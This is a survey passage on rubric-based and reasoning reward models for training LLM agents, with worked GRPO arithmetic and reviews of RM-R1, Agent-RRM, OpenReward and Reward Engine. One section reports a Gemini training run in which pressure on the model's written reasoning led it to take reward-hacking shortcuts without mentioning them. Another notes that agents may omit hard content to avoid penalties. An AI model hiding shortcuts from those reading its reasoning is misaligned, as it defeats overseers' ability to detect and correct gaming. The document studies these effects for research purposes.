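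| Implicit, model-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

The best rubric reward is 12 points ahead of the plain mark, but showing the judge a reference answer without any rubric gives 7.8 of those points. Much of the advantage may therefore come from the information in the reference answer, and only the rest from dividing that information into criteria.

The team also removed parts of the rubric to see what each contributed. The trained model scored 37.2% with all criteria, 37.2% without the pitfalls, and 38.8% without the importance labels. Only cutting the rubric down to its essential criteria lowered the score, to 34.9%. These small differences are hard to interpret because what appears to be the same full-rubric setup scored 35.9% in the table above.

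The paper suggests that the pitfalls had no measurable effect because the model writing them sees only the question and a reference answer, so it has to guess what the policy will get wrong. If the policy never commits the fault, all its attempts score the same on that criterion. DR Tulu avoids this problem by basing its negative criteria on faults in the policy's current attempts.

Seeing the rubric also helped judges of every size tested to score a practitioner-approved answer above a deliberately altered version of it, and the smallest judges improved most. The test used about 3,000 HealthBench questions. Spotting such alterations is a narrower test than agreeing with people about two naturally different answers.

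### Required, bonus and penalty criteria

Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, give penalties a separate term. They work at Surge AI, a company that employs domain experts to write training data, and they divide a rubric into required, bonus and penalty criteria. The reward is

r = share of required criteria met + α × (share of bonus criteria met) − β × (share of penalty criteria violated),

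where α and β set the strength of the last two terms. The aim is for a bonus criterion to add reward without making its omission costly, and for a penalty criterion to make a violation costly without rewarding mere avoidance.

GRPO advantages don't preserve these properties of the raw reward. Suppose four attempts meet all the required criteria, one of them violates the only penalty criterion, and β is 0.5. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0.5, and the advantages are +0.58 for each of the three clean attempts and −1.73 for the other, so training still reinforces avoiding the violation. Likewise, an attempt that misses a bonus falls below the average if the others earn it. With a fixed rubric and no clipping, the three-part reward trains exactly like an ordinary weighted sum whose weights include α and β.

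Neither of the paper's two training runs provides evidence about penalties. In the first, Mehta and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to follow complicated instructions, using about 900 prompts with 10 to 40 expert criteria each. They set both α and β to 0, so the reward was the share of criteria met. That share rose from 57.9% to 73.4% on held-out prompts, almost level with an untrained model about 60 times larger. On MultiChallenge, an outside benchmark of long conversations, the score rose from 41.1% to 51.2%. These figures come from a single run.

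The second run used CoreCraft, a simulation of customer support at a fictional seller of computer parts (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026, *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT*). It contains more than 2,500 records, including customers, orders and policies, and agents use 23 tools to search them, update tickets and process returns. Experts wrote the tasks and the rubrics. A typical criterion is that the response should identify that a power supply is too weak for the customer's graphics card.

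*ComplexConstraints and Beyond* says both runs used the three-part reward but gives values for α and β only for the first. The CoreCraft paper defines its reward as the share of criteria met, without a bonus or penalty term. By that definition, the penalty terms were also switched off in the CoreCraft run.

The CoreCraft team trained GLM 4.6, an open model with 357 billion parameters, for one pass through 1,000 tasks, with 16 attempts per task. The model improved on 150 held-out tasks and on benchmarks that it had not trained on:

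| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| CoreCraft, all criteria met | 25.4% | 36.8% |
| τ²-Bench Retail (customer service) | 68.7% | 76.1% |
| Toolathlon (long tasks in many applications) | 18.8% | 25.6% |
| BFCL Parallel (several tool calls at once) | 91.0% | 95.5% |

The share of Toolathlon tasks that the agent completed in all three runs rose from 9.3% to 17.6%, so it also became more consistent. The outside benchmarks use their own grading, so the gains can't come only from learning to score well with the training judge. But the team didn't train a comparison model with a different reward or with simpler tasks. The results show that a reward equal to the plain share of expert criteria met can train a capable agent, but not whether another formula would have done better.

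The CoreCraft judge also scored only the final response. If the agent opened the wrong customer's account and the response didn't mention it, the judge would have had little evidence for applying a penalty criterion for that error. Some methods instead penalize individual steps, as TRCA does for invalid actions.

When all criteria have equal weight, a topic with more criteria counts for more. If the weekly-report rubric had a separate criterion for each of six tasks planned for next week, those tasks together would count six times as much as the completion rate. Mehta and colleagues advise experts not to split criteria beyond the smallest *meaningful* unit. They argue that splitting further can push training towards answers that are confidently wrong but resemble correct ones.

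### What a gate teaches

CoreCraft uses a gate for evaluation, where one unmet criterion fails the whole task, but gives partial credit in training. An agent with a 95% chance of meeting each of 20 criteria, independently of the others, meets all of them only 36% of the time. If an agent passes a difficult task 5% of the time, 44% of groups of 16 attempts contain no passes. The agent would learn nothing from those groups if the reward were 1 for a complete pass and 0 otherwise. Partial credit still separates an attempt that meets 28 of 30 criteria from one that meets 15.

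A gate on a single fault has a milder form of the same problem. If all four weekly reports contain an invented figure, all four score 0, and the agent can't learn that some of them found the main problem. With a penalty-only term, every report loses the same 0.5, so the score differences due to content remain. Neither method can use these four reports to teach the agent to stop inventing figures, because all four contain one.

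Heavy penalties and gates also affect how much an agent attempts. Suppose that a complete report contains an invented figure with probability p, while an empty report contains none. The expected penalty-only reward of the complete report is

1 − p × V / 10,

and the empty report gets 0. With a weight of 5, the complete report is always the better choice. If the weight is 20, the empty report becomes better once p exceeds one half. A gate never makes the empty report better, since the complete report is still worth 1 − p. But a half-finished report that is certain to be clean earns 0.5, which beats the complete one when p exceeds one half.

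A policy trained with such a reward can learn to omit whatever it often gets wrong. The manager may want the agent to omit a cost estimate it cannot support, but not the completion rate. The positive criterion for the completion rate therefore needs enough weight that trying to report it earns more reward on average than omitting it.

Harsher penalties also make the judge's mistakes reduce the reward more. If the judge wrongly detects a fault in a complete, clean report, the report loses 0.33 under signed weights, 0.5 under the penalty-only term and the full 1 under the gate. In an example from Mehta and colleagues, a criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the judge wrongly objected to the words "his heart". The criterion's writer fixed it by defining poetic alliteration more precisely. The team tests each criterion by editing an answer so that the correct verdict reverses,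 then checking that the judge's verdict reverses too. This test is most important for criteria that act as gates.

A gate can also grant full marks. *Reward and Guidance through Rubrics* (Bi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains models on questions from science and other subjects that have checkable answers. Its factual criteria cover the final answer and intermediate results, and its process criteria cover the steps and logic of the reasoning. An answer that meets every factual criterion gets a reward of 1, regardless of its process verdicts. Otherwise, the program computes the weighted sum of all the criteria, factual and process. The model therefore loses nothing for solving a problem by an unexpected route, and it still gets credit for sound steps when its result is wrong.

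Adding process criteria to the reward improved benchmark scores only slightly. Bi and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with different rewards and compared average scores on a dozen benchmarks. The model scored 52.3 with a reward for the final answer alone, 53.5 with factual criteria, and 53.7 with factual and process criteria together. They used the best checkpoint from each run, so a difference of 0.2 could easily be noise. In their full method, where the model also revises its best attempt using the criteria it failed, process criteria raised the score somewhat more, from 55.2 to 55.8.

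Bi and colleagues also subtract 0.0001 from the reward for each token beyond a target of about 2,000, so an answer 2,000 tokens over the target loses 0.2. They skip the division by the standard deviation. Rescaling the rubric score would therefore change the training in their setup by making the length penalty heavier or lighter relative to the criteria.

This gate suits questions where any valid route to the right answer is acceptable, but it would be risky for an agent that handles refunds. If the customer received the correct amount and the closing message was accurate, all the factual criteria could pass, and the program would ignore a process criterion about opening another customer's account. To prevent this, the gate has to withhold the reward when the agent commits misconduct, even if the result is right.

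### Training pressure on the model's written reasoning

A penalty discourages whatever triggers the judge's verdict, which may differ from the fault the developer had in mind. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google observed this. The developers had accidentally applied a penalty for *reward hacking* to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means taking shortcuts that raise the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

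Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that the run was small and did not contribute to any released model. Over the course of training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent, but features of the model's solutions that indicate hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

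Together, these figures suggest a large increase in shortcuts that the model did not mention in its reasoning. If the 26% rise applies to the shortcuts themselves, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number left unmentioned grew from about 11 to about 46. This estimate is rough because Google measured features associated with hacking and did not count confirmed cases. In a comparable run, the model's reasoning was no longer visible to the process that assigned rewards, and the hacking-related wording stayed roughly constant. This supports the view that pressure on the reasoning made the model mention shortcuts less often.

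The same risk applies to a rubric for agents, because the judge may read the whole trajectory. Suppose a penalty criterion for the weekly report reads "The agent decides to estimate the completion rate without opening the source files". The judge would spot this most easily if the agent wrote down its decision, so the agent could avoid the penalty either by opening the files or by estimating the rate without saying so. Leaving the decision out of its reasoning would no longer help if the criterion were based on whether the log of tool calls shows that the agent opened the files.

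## What do explicit reasoning and written critiques add to a score?

To mark the completion rate in the weekly report, a judge has to recompute it from the source rows. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token can depend on the ones before it, so a judge that writes out the calculation first can use the result when it gives the mark. A judge that gives the mark first has to reach it without any written working. Consistent with this, the survey of reward models by Liu and colleagues reports that how well a generative reward model judges is closely related to how well its base model reasons, especially in maths and coding. If the source rows aren't in the trajectory, reasoning isn't enough, and the judge also needs a tool to open them.

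A *critique*, the judge's written account of what is wrong with a trajectory, may also be useful in its own right. For example, an agent can learn from "You never counted the rows" which step it missed, which it can't learn from a score of 0.4.

### Writing the standard before applying it

*RM-R1* (Chen, Li et al., 2025) trains a pairwise judge that classifies each question before comparing two answers. For a chat request, the judge writes a weighted rubric, justifies the weights, compares the answers against the rubric and names the better one. For a maths or coding problem, it solves the problem itself and compares the answers with its solution. The judge first learns to imitate about 8,700 written judgements from stronger models such as o3. GRPO then gives it +1 for choosing the answer labelled as better and −1 otherwise, regardless of the quality of its rubric.

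The 32-billion-parameter version averaged 81.2% on three benchmarks of preference pairs. The same base model, trained on the same data to give only the verdict, averaged 77.4%. Most of that gap comes from one benchmark, RMB, where the first model scored 73.0% and the verdict-only model scored 65.9%. On RewardBench, they scored 91.4% and 90.9%. Adding an instruction to write rubrics during reinforcement learning raised the RewardBench score only slightly, from 89.5% to 90.1%.

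*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DeepSeek-GRM, a reward model built on Google's Gemma-2-27B. The model writes principles for each question, critiques the answers based on those principles, and then gives each answer its own score from 1 to 10. Without the principles, its average over four tests fell from 69.9 to 67.5.

Asking an untrained judge to write its own principles is less reliable. GPT-4o scored 76.1 on a set of hard chat comparisons without principles and 75.9 with its own. It reached 77.8 only with principles that the researchers had filtered to keep those that led to the correct verdict. Gemma-2-27B's own principles raised its score on the chat set from 59.1 to 64.0, but did not improve its score on a test of instruction-following.

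Written judgements also vary from one run to the next, so a developer can combine several. Adding up the scores from 32 runs of DeepSeek-GRM raised its average from 67.9 for a single sampled run to 71.0. The average rose to 72.8 when another reward model first discarded the less trustworthy half of the judgements. An ordinary scalar model gains nothing from repeated runs, because it returns the same number every time. Repeated runs also take a lot of compute. Judging each of the 16 attempts in a GRPO group separately, 32 times each, requires 512 judgements per task.

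The reasoning model did not score higher on every benchmark. On a benchmark of answers with verifiable correctness, DeepSeek-GRM scored 59.8, or 63.2 with all 32 runs and the filter, while a scalar model that Liu and colleagues trained from the same base with compatible data scored 66.7.

### Agent-RRM: a trace, a critique and a score

RM-R1 and DeepSeek-GRM judge answers to prompts. Fan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents*, extend the idea to whole trajectories. Their agent can search the web, open pages, run Python and read files, images and audio. Their reward model, Agent-RRM, reads a trajectory without seeing the right answer and writes three things:

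- **A reasoning trace** that examines whether the agent's logic holds together and whether it used its tools sensibly.
- **A critique**, short enough to show to the agent, that lists the faults it should fix.
- **A score** from 0 to 1 for the trajectory as a whole.

To make training data, the team collected trajectories from eight models and had GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, write all three parts for each. The labelling prompt works as a general rubric that covers whether the agent called tools when it needed them, gave them valid inputs, verified its guesses and avoided inventing results. The criteria have no weights, so the labeller sets the overall score itself, much like the implicit version of *Rubrics as Rewards*. The team then trained Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, to imitate 28,000 of these judgements, followed by GRPO on another 90,000 examples. The paper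 says GRPO was meant to calibrate the scores but doesn't state the reward used.

The agent, also based on Qwen3-8B, then trains on

R = R_rule + λ × R_model,

where R_rule checks the final answer, R_model is Agent-RRM's score, and λ is 0.3. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer after flawless work gets 0.3 and a right answer after dreadful work still gets 1. The score therefore can't lift a wrong answer above a right one. It matters most when all the attempts at a question fail, since R_rule alone would then make every advantage zero.

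Fan and colleagues tested three ways to use Agent-RRM, naming them Reagent-C, Reagent-R and Reagent-U. GAIA is a benchmark of questions that require an assistant to search and use tools. Its text-only part has 103 tasks.

| Version | Use of Agent-RRM | GAIA score | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 21.4% | 22 |
| Reagent-C | Critique at inference, no training | 25.2% | 26 |
| Trained on correctness alone | None | 34.0% | 35 |
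| Reagent-R | Score added to the training reward | 36.9% | 38 |
| Reagent-U | Score and critique during training | 43.7% | 45 |

Reagent-C can't be compared directly with the trained versions, which start from a model that had already imitated 55,600 successful trajectories by DeepSeek-V3.1.

### How critiques enter the training

In Reagent-U, the agent attempts a question, receives a critique, and tries again, given both the earlier attempt and the critique. GRPO then pools the first and revised attempts in one group and computes the mean and standard deviation of their rewards.

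Suppose two first attempts at the weekly report both state a completion rate of 92%. The critiques point out that the agent never counted the rows, and both revisions give 78%. Leaving the model score aside, each first attempt gets a reward of 0 and each revision gets 1. If the first attempts and revisions were in separate groups, every advantage would be 0. In the pooled group, the first attempts get an advantage of −1 and the revisions get +1, so the critiques have produced a difference the agent can learn from.

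Training makes the revisions more likely when a critique is present, but the finished agent works without one. The training therefore has to improve attempts made without a critique too, through the parameters that produce both kinds of attempt. Reagent-U scored 43.7% on single attempts with no critique, so whatever it gained in training did not depend on having one at test time.

The team also varied λ. Performance rose at first, levelled off between 0.2 and 0.4, and dipped slightly at 0.5. Fan and colleagues suggest that a heavy weight may emphasise intermediate steps at the expense of finishing the task. The arithmetic of GRPO shows where this could happen. If the attempts in a group are all right or all wrong, raising λ from 0.3 to 0.5 changes nothing, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it. Only mixed groups are affected:

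| Attempt | Model score | Advantage, λ = 0 | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, careful work | 0.9 | +1 | +1.16 | +1.24 |
| Right answer, careless work | 0.3 | +1 | +0.81 | +0.69 |
| Wrong answer, careful work | 0.8 | −1 | −0.81 | −0.69 |
| Wrong answer, careless work | 0.2 | −1 | −1.16 | −1.24 |

As λ grows, training reinforces careless successes less and discourages careful failures less. That may be what the developer wants, if the model score is reliable. But if Agent-RRM scores an unusual method as careless, the agent gets less credit for a method that works. The dip could also be noise, because the test of λ used only two benchmarks, and one of them, AIME24, has only 30 maths problems, so each is worth 3.3 points.

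### How much of the gain comes from the critiques?

On GAIA, adding the score led to three more solved tasks, and adding the critiques led to another seven. With 103 tasks, a result near 40% has a standard error of about 5 points, so these gains are weak evidence on their own. The paper's full set of twelve benchmarks is more persuasive, since Reagent-U beat training on correctness alone on every one. Averaged over all twelve, the score added 3.6 points and the critiques another 2.2, so GAIA alone overstates how much the critiques help.

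The critiques may not account for even the 2.2 points. Reagent-U learns from both a first and a revised attempt, while Reagent-R learns only from a first attempt, so Reagent-U has twice as many trajectories if the group size stays the same. Reagent-C also gets two tries, while the base model gets one. Neither the experiments nor the appendices include the obvious control, an agent that revises its work without a critique.

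One of the paper's examples shows why the control matters. A maths problem asked how many hours each of four painters worked, and the agent wrongly divided the 189 hours by four. The critique didn't mention this error. It criticized a Python call for printing no output and for being unnecessary, since the agent "already had the answer". The agent then solved the problem anyway. In the other example, the critique seems to have helped. The agent had to find the explosive force of the Tunguska event according to *Encyclopedia Britannica*, and guessed 5 megatons from search snippets. The critique pointed out that the agent had never opened the article. On the second try, the agent opened it, found 15 megatons, and named the right nuclear test.

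Agent-RRM was trained to match GPT-OSS-120B, and the paper reports no human check of whether its critiques or scores are accurate. On the benchmarks, another model compares each final answer with an answer key. The results show that Agent-RRM can help an agent find short, checkable answers when the training reward already checks those answers. For a customer's complaint there may be no R_rule, so a persuasive wrong attempt could outrank a right one. Fan and colleagues leave open-ended applications to future work.

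### ToolRM and the value of a second opinion

*One Model to Critique Them All* (Li, Tu and colleagues, 2025) introduces ToolRM, a judge that assesses an agent's next message, typically one or more tool calls. Five models proposed messages for existing conversations, and a program scored each proposal by how well its function names and arguments matched a known good call. The researchers used the scored proposals to build 30,000 pairs, then trained ToolRM with GRPO, rewarding it for picking the higher-scoring proposal in each pair. They had first tried training a judge to predict each proposal's score, but it learned to mimic the distribution of scores instead of analysing the calls.

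The researchers never rewarded ToolRM for its critiques during training, so they tested separately whether it could write useful ones. It criticised tool calls by a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which then revised them. Accuracy on 823 tasks was 11.4 points higher than without a critic, but an untrained version of the critic also raised it by 9.4 points. Training added the other 2.0 points and cut the critic's average output from 3,211 tokens to 1,111.

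On the same tasks, using ToolRM to pick the best of up to 16 calls gained only 3.2 points. Picking can only return a call the agent has already made, whereas a critique can add new information, which may simply be the answer. ToolRM, unlike the small agent, reasons at length before writing, and it is prompted to advise on how to revise the call. (Agent-RRM's labelling prompt, by contrast, forbids hints towards the correct answer.) Some of the 11.4 points may therefore come from a stronger reasoner supplying the correct arguments for the call. Li and colleagues don't say whether the agent without a critic got a second attempt.

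Written reasoning was not essential for choosing between tool calls. On a benchmark of correct and incorrect calls, training raised ToolRM's accuracy from 57.6% to 71.9%, while Claude 4 Sonnet scored 64.2%. A 7-billion-parameter scalar model trained on general preference data scored 71.2% without writing any reasoning. The test was harder for ToolRM because it had to choose correctly with the calls in both orders. Random guessing would therefore score 25% for ToolRM and 50% for the scalar model. Written criteria did help ToolRM, which scored 68.7% when its training prompt left out the list of tool-use criteria.

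### Do the written reasons determine the score?

A judge's explanation may be the reasoning that led to the score, or it may be a plausible justification for a verdict the model would have given anyway. Rewarding only the verdict does not favour explanations of the first kind. RM-R1's early training may even encourage after-the-fact justification, since the stronger models that wrote its examples were shown the preference they had to justify. When DeepSeek-GRM's developers put the correct choice in the prompt, they noticed shortcuts in some of the critiques, especially on reasoning tasks.

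One way to test whether reasoning or a critique affects a score is to change the text and see whether the score changes. The DeepSeek-GRM experiments come close to this with CLoud, a design that writes a critique and then produces a number through a separate scoring layer. CLoud's scores hardly changed across samples, even though its critiques varied a lot. Combining eight samples raised CLoud's average by only 0.3 points, compared with 2.7 for DeepSeek-GRM, which writes its scores as part of the text. CLoud's critique therefore seems to have had little influence on its score. Agent-RRM also writes its score after its critique, so the critique can affect the score, but Fan and colleagues didn't edit critiques to test this.

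*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares a judge's reasons with those human experts gave for preferring one answer. In one example, a user wanted adverts of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. The experts' four reasons included that one answer left out the name and broke the limit. OpenAI's o3 matched three of the four. The smaller o3-mini chose the same answer as o3 but cited its emojis and labels as strengths, and matched none of the experts' reasons. Over the whole test, the two models had similar accuracy, but o3-mini recovered almost 50% less of the experts' reasoning. The best of 19 models recovered only about 40%.

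A judge can reach the correct verdict but give a poor reason for it, as in one published RM-R1 judgement. The judge compares two lists of sickle-cell disease symptoms, gives accuracy the most weight, and marks one list down for including vision loss. But vision loss is a known complication, because the disease can damage the retina.

A judge's poor reasoning may harm training even when it doesn't lower benchmark accuracy. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) compared Qwen3-14B with RRM-32B, a reasoning judge from Microsoft. Their accuracy differed by less than a point on three benchmarks. However, 37% to 62% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts rested on reasons that didn't match the reference, compared with 20% to 40% for Qwen3-14B. The same 8-billion-parameter policy was then trained with each judge. The reward rose in both runs, but the policy improved with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B.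 The experiment can't establish that the reasons caused the collapse, because it used only two judges and they differ in other ways too. Gemini 3 Pro also prepared the reference reasons and decided what matched them, so the percentages mostly reflect how often each judge agreed with a stronger model.

GPT-OSS-120B, which produced Agent-RRM's labels, gave mismatched reasons for 16% to 41% of its correct verdicts when comparing chat answers. The rate may differ for agent trajectories, but these results are still a good reason to check a sample of the labels by hand.

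### Rewarding the reasons

Training on verdicts alone can let bad reasons through, so two methods reward the reasons as well. Wang and colleagues multiply the reward for a correct verdict by a measure of how well the judge's reasons match the human ones, with more credit for matches near the top of the judge's list. This raised the match from 25% to 37%, reversing a decline seen under verdict-only training. Lai and colleagues give a reward only if both the verdict and the reasons pass. For a 14-billion-parameter judge on one benchmark, this cut the share of correct verdicts with mismatched reasons from 46.9% under verdict-only training to 29.2%, while accuracy barely changed. Both methods need reference reasons, and they can penalise a judge for finding a real fault that the reference missed.

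Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, measure whether the text helps its reader. They train a planner to write reasoning for a second, frozen model, which produces the final answer. The reward is

R = 0.5 × correctness + 0.5 × quality × uplift,

where quality is a rubric-based score for the reasoning, and uplift is the frozen model's success rate with the reasoning minus its success rate without it. If the reasoning scores 0.8 for quality and raises the success rate from 40% to 70%, the second term is worth 0.12. Well-written reasoning that changes nothing adds nothing, and reasoning that does harm costs points. With planners based on Qwen2.5-7B, this reward produced averages of 54.9% on code and 69.2% on maths, compared with 52.3% and 64.7% when the reward was correctness alone.

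The same subtraction would work for critiques. A developer could have the agent revise its work several times with the critique and several times without it, then credit the critique only with the difference. If the agent usually corrects the painters problem without the critique, the complaint about the Python call would get no credit. Han and colleagues tested only maths and code, where a program can count the successes. For a weekly report, a judge would have to count them, so the measured uplift would be only as trustworthy as that judge.

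## How can a judge check claims that the text alone cannot settle?

A judge can't tell by reasoning alone that the weekly report's 92% should be 78%, because the source rows are in another file. One remedy is to give the judge tools and let it decide what to look up. The other is to attach a fixed procedure to the criterion, such as a program that recomputes the rate, and run it on every attempt.

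A judge with tools can investigate claims that nobody anticipated, but it may check one attempt more closely than another. This is a problem under GRPO because if the judge recomputes the rate in one report and accepts it unchecked in the next, the difference in reward partly reflects how closely the judge checked each one. A fixed check treats all attempts alike, but a mistake in it affects all of them.

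### OpenReward, a judge that searches

*OPENREWARD* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) trains a pairwise judge for long answers that depend on outside knowledge. The judge applies the same four criteria to every question: factual correctness, clarity, completeness and helpfulness. It reads the question and both answers, reasons briefly about what needs checking, and writes a search query. It can search a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, a collection of scientific papers, or the medical database PubMed. After reading the results, it searches again or names the better answer. It is prompted to stop searching after two failed attempts.

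The judge is based on Qwen2.5-7B and trained with GRPO, using five judgements per pair of answers. Because a verdict is either right or wrong, the reward simplifies to

R = V + λ × V × T,

where V is 1 for the right verdict and 0 otherwise, T is 1 if the judge chose a suitable tool and 0 otherwise, and λ is 0.5. A right verdict therefore earns 1.5 with a suitable tool and 1 without one. A wrong verdict earns 0 however well the judge searched.

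Hu and colleagues tested two changes to this rule. When they rewarded only the verdict, the judge stopped searching and guessed from its existing knowledge. When they rewarded tool use regardless of the verdict, it searched far too much. The second result comes from how GRPO compares each judgement's reward with the group's average. If all five verdicts on a pair are wrong, the original rule gives each of them 0 and the judge learns nothing from the pair. If tool use is rewarded regardless of the verdict, the judgements that used a suitable tool score above the average, so training reinforces searching that led to a wrong verdict.

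### Training pairs made with and without a document

The judge needs pairs of long answers in which one is known to be better. Hu and colleagues produce them without human labels. They have a language model write a question from a document, then have a model answer it twice, once with the document and once without. They treat the answer written with the document as the better one. This gave about 27,000 training pairs and 2,000 test pairs.

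The table shows how often each judge chose the answer written with the document. Guessing would score 50%.

| Judge | Search tools | Wikipedia | Science | Medicine | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Yes | 77.0% | 48.0% | 34.0% | 53.0% |
| GPT-4o | No | 70.0% | 48.2% | 44.0% | 54.1% |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 76.4% | 58.6% | 53.4% | 62.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Yes | 75.6% | 56.1% | 58.0% | 63.2% |
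| RM-R1, 7B | No | 55.4% | 54.8% | 52.3% | 54.2% |
| RM-R1, 7B, trained on the new pairs | No | 66.0% | 73.0% | 65.0% | 68.0% |
| OpenReward, 7B | Yes | 93.0% | 90.0% | 91.0% | 91.3% |

OpenReward is 28 points ahead of the best prompted model with tools, but searching doesn't account for all of that lead. RM-R1 gained almost 14 points from training on the new pairs without any tools, which put it ahead of every prompted model with tools. It must have learned to recognise something in the answers themselves, which a judge can learn to do without checking facts. That could be a difference like the one in a sample pair from the paper, where one answer opens by stating that the provided information does not cover the topic, while the other goes straight to the specific research competition behind the question.

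The other 23 points, the gap between the retrained RM-R1 and OpenReward, are better evidence that searching helps. But the way the pairs were made may have contributed to this gap too. A search can find the document one answer was written from, and the judge then only has to notice which answer matches it. That is easier than finding one wrong figure in a report whose other figures all match their sources.

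The medical results also give reason to doubt the labels. A judge that simply lacked medical knowledge would score about 50%, but DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 34%, so it usually preferred the answer written without the document. Either fluent but unsupported answers misled it, or many of the answers it preferred were better and were mislabelled. Three volunteers rated the factuality of judgements on a three-point scale and gave OpenReward 2.83 and DeepSeek-V3.1 2.47. This favours the first explanation, but they rated only 30 cases from each of five datasets.

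OpenReward's lead is much smaller on benchmarks made by other researchers. It scored 79.4% on PandaLM, against 77.7% for RRM-7B, a smaller version of Microsoft's reasoning judge. On RewardBench it scored 77.7% and RRM-7B scored 78.5%. OpenReward's average across the two was 0.4 points higher, with 27,000 training examples to RRM-7B's 420,000. It beat RM-R1 by 6.7 points on PandaLM and 9.3 on RewardBench. Searching probably matters less on RewardBench, where answers average 93 tokens, compared with about 600 in the new test sets.

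A cleaner test would use the same document for both answers and change a few facts in one, as Zhu and colleagues did with their corrupted reports.

### Opening the agent's files

OpenReward couldn't correct the weekly report, because no public collection contains the company's source rows. Hu and colleagues leave code and database tools to future work, but other developers already give judges such tools. The judge in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) assesses one criterion at a time. It can inspect the agent's trajectory, files and final environment, and it runs Python to check computed values in spreadsheets. Its instructions are to treat the final state as the truth, to use the trajectory for clues about what to check, and not to pass a criterion solely because the agent claimed to have done the work.

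Converting a file to text before judging it can remove the evidence. A typed 78% and a formula that yields 78% may look identical as text, but only the formula updates when the source rows change. The evaluator in *Verify by Doing* (2026) inspects a workbook's internal structure to check whether it contains a real pivot table, because the displayed totals can't show that.

*Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) adds that the wording of a criterion doesn't show which files a judge will need, so the judge has to work that out as it goes. The paper also requires read-only access, because a judge that recalculated or saved the workbook might otherwise assess its own changes.

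### Reward Engine, a check for every criterion

Feng and colleagues, whose weekly report is the running example, attach a stored procedure to each criterion. The procedure may be a program that recomputes the completion rate, or a model that first finds the relevant evidence and then judges it. Feng and colleagues call a criterion a *testcase* if it covers required correctness and is scored pass or fail, and a *rubric* if it covers graded quality and is scored fail, partial or full. Elsewhere in the literature, both would be criteria of one rubric.

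Every check returns a *receipt*, which records the evidence it inspected and whether it ran properly, along with a judgement if it can reach one. If the expected value is 78% and the observed value is 92%, the judgement is a failure. If the source file lacks the necessary rows, the check returns no judgement, and if the program crashes, the receipt records an error. A developer who scored all three outcomes as 0 would punish the agent for a broken check.

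Three language models draft the requirements from the task alone, then revise them after reading three initial attempts. Another model merges the drafts, and a builder turns each requirement into a check. None of them sees the benchmark's hidden answers or scores. If every model misses a requirement, the later steps may not reveal the omission.

### Testing the checks before using them

A check can also be wrong, for example by reading the wrong column or allowing too much rounding. Reward Engine therefore tests its own checks with three kinds of cases: *control* cases that should pass, *error* cases that break the requirement, and *boundary* cases that nearly meet it. Other language models label the cases without seeing the checks or the expected labels.

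Suppose the first version of the completion-rate check passes any figure within five points of the recomputed rate. It correctly passes reports that give the rate as "78%" or "0.78" and fails the one with 92%. But it also passes a report with 75%, which the reference label marks as a failure. One repair accepts only the exact text "78%". This correctly fails the 75% report but also fails the one with "0.78", so the system rejects the repair. A second repair reads both formats and allows a difference of half a point. The system can accept this one because it corrects the mistake and still agrees with the reference labels on the other reports.

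If G is the set of cases on which the checks agree with the reference labels, this rule guarantees that

G before the repair ⊆ G after the repair.

The system also rejects a repair if any case still has no judgement. The guarantee covers only the cases that the attacker generated, and it preserves wrong labels as well as right ones. Feng and colleagues didn't measure how accurate the models' labels are. *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks, relies on people for this step. Its developers turn expert-revised rubrics into code, compare the code's score with an expert's on each item, and revise until the two are close enough. Unlike Reward Engine, this takes expert time for every task.

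### What the frozen checks improved

After testing, the checks stay fixed while the agent works. The agent makes three attempts in each round. For the first, it gets only the task. For the second, it also gets the checks and up to two rounds of feedback on its failures. For the third, it gets the task and a separate suggestion, but not the checks. Three models rank the attempts. The system delivers the first attempt unless another ranks higher and fails no check that the first one passed.

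Feng and colleagues tried this on 50 office tasks from WorkBuddy Bench and 104 tasks from Claw-Eval, using DeepSeek V4 Flash as the agent. They first compared the frozen checks with each benchmark's own grader. Among pairs of attempts that the grader had ranked, the higher-ranked attempt passed at least as large a share of the criteria as the other in 82.3% of pairs on WorkBuddy and 80.5% on Claw-Eval. These figures include ties, so they may overstate how often the checks identified the better attempt. The system may also have seen some of the attempts while building the checks. The comparison doesn't show whether the checks agree with people's judgments.

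They also measured consistency as the share of tasks on which all three runs passed:

| Output delivered | WorkBuddy, mean score | WorkBuddy, all three pass | Claw-Eval, mean score | Claw-Eval, all three pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 81.1 | 45.0% | 89.4 | 78.4% |
| Always the revised attempt | 81.1 | 56.0% | 91.0 | 87.5% |
| Attempt chosen by the system | 82.2 | 54.0% | 91.5 | 83.7% |

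Letting the system choose which attempt to deliver raised consistency on both benchmarks, but the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from 0 to 19 points on WorkBuddy and from −1.5 to 12.2 on Claw-Eval. Always delivering the revised attempt raised consistency more, and its intervals exclude zero on both benchmarks. The feedback from failed checks therefore seems to have improved consistency more than the selection did.

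It is unclear how much of the gain comes from the checks, because the system also makes many more model calls than the agent alone and carries lessons from one run to the next. Feng and colleagues didn't test whether repeated attempts with an ordinary judge would do as well with the same amount of compute.

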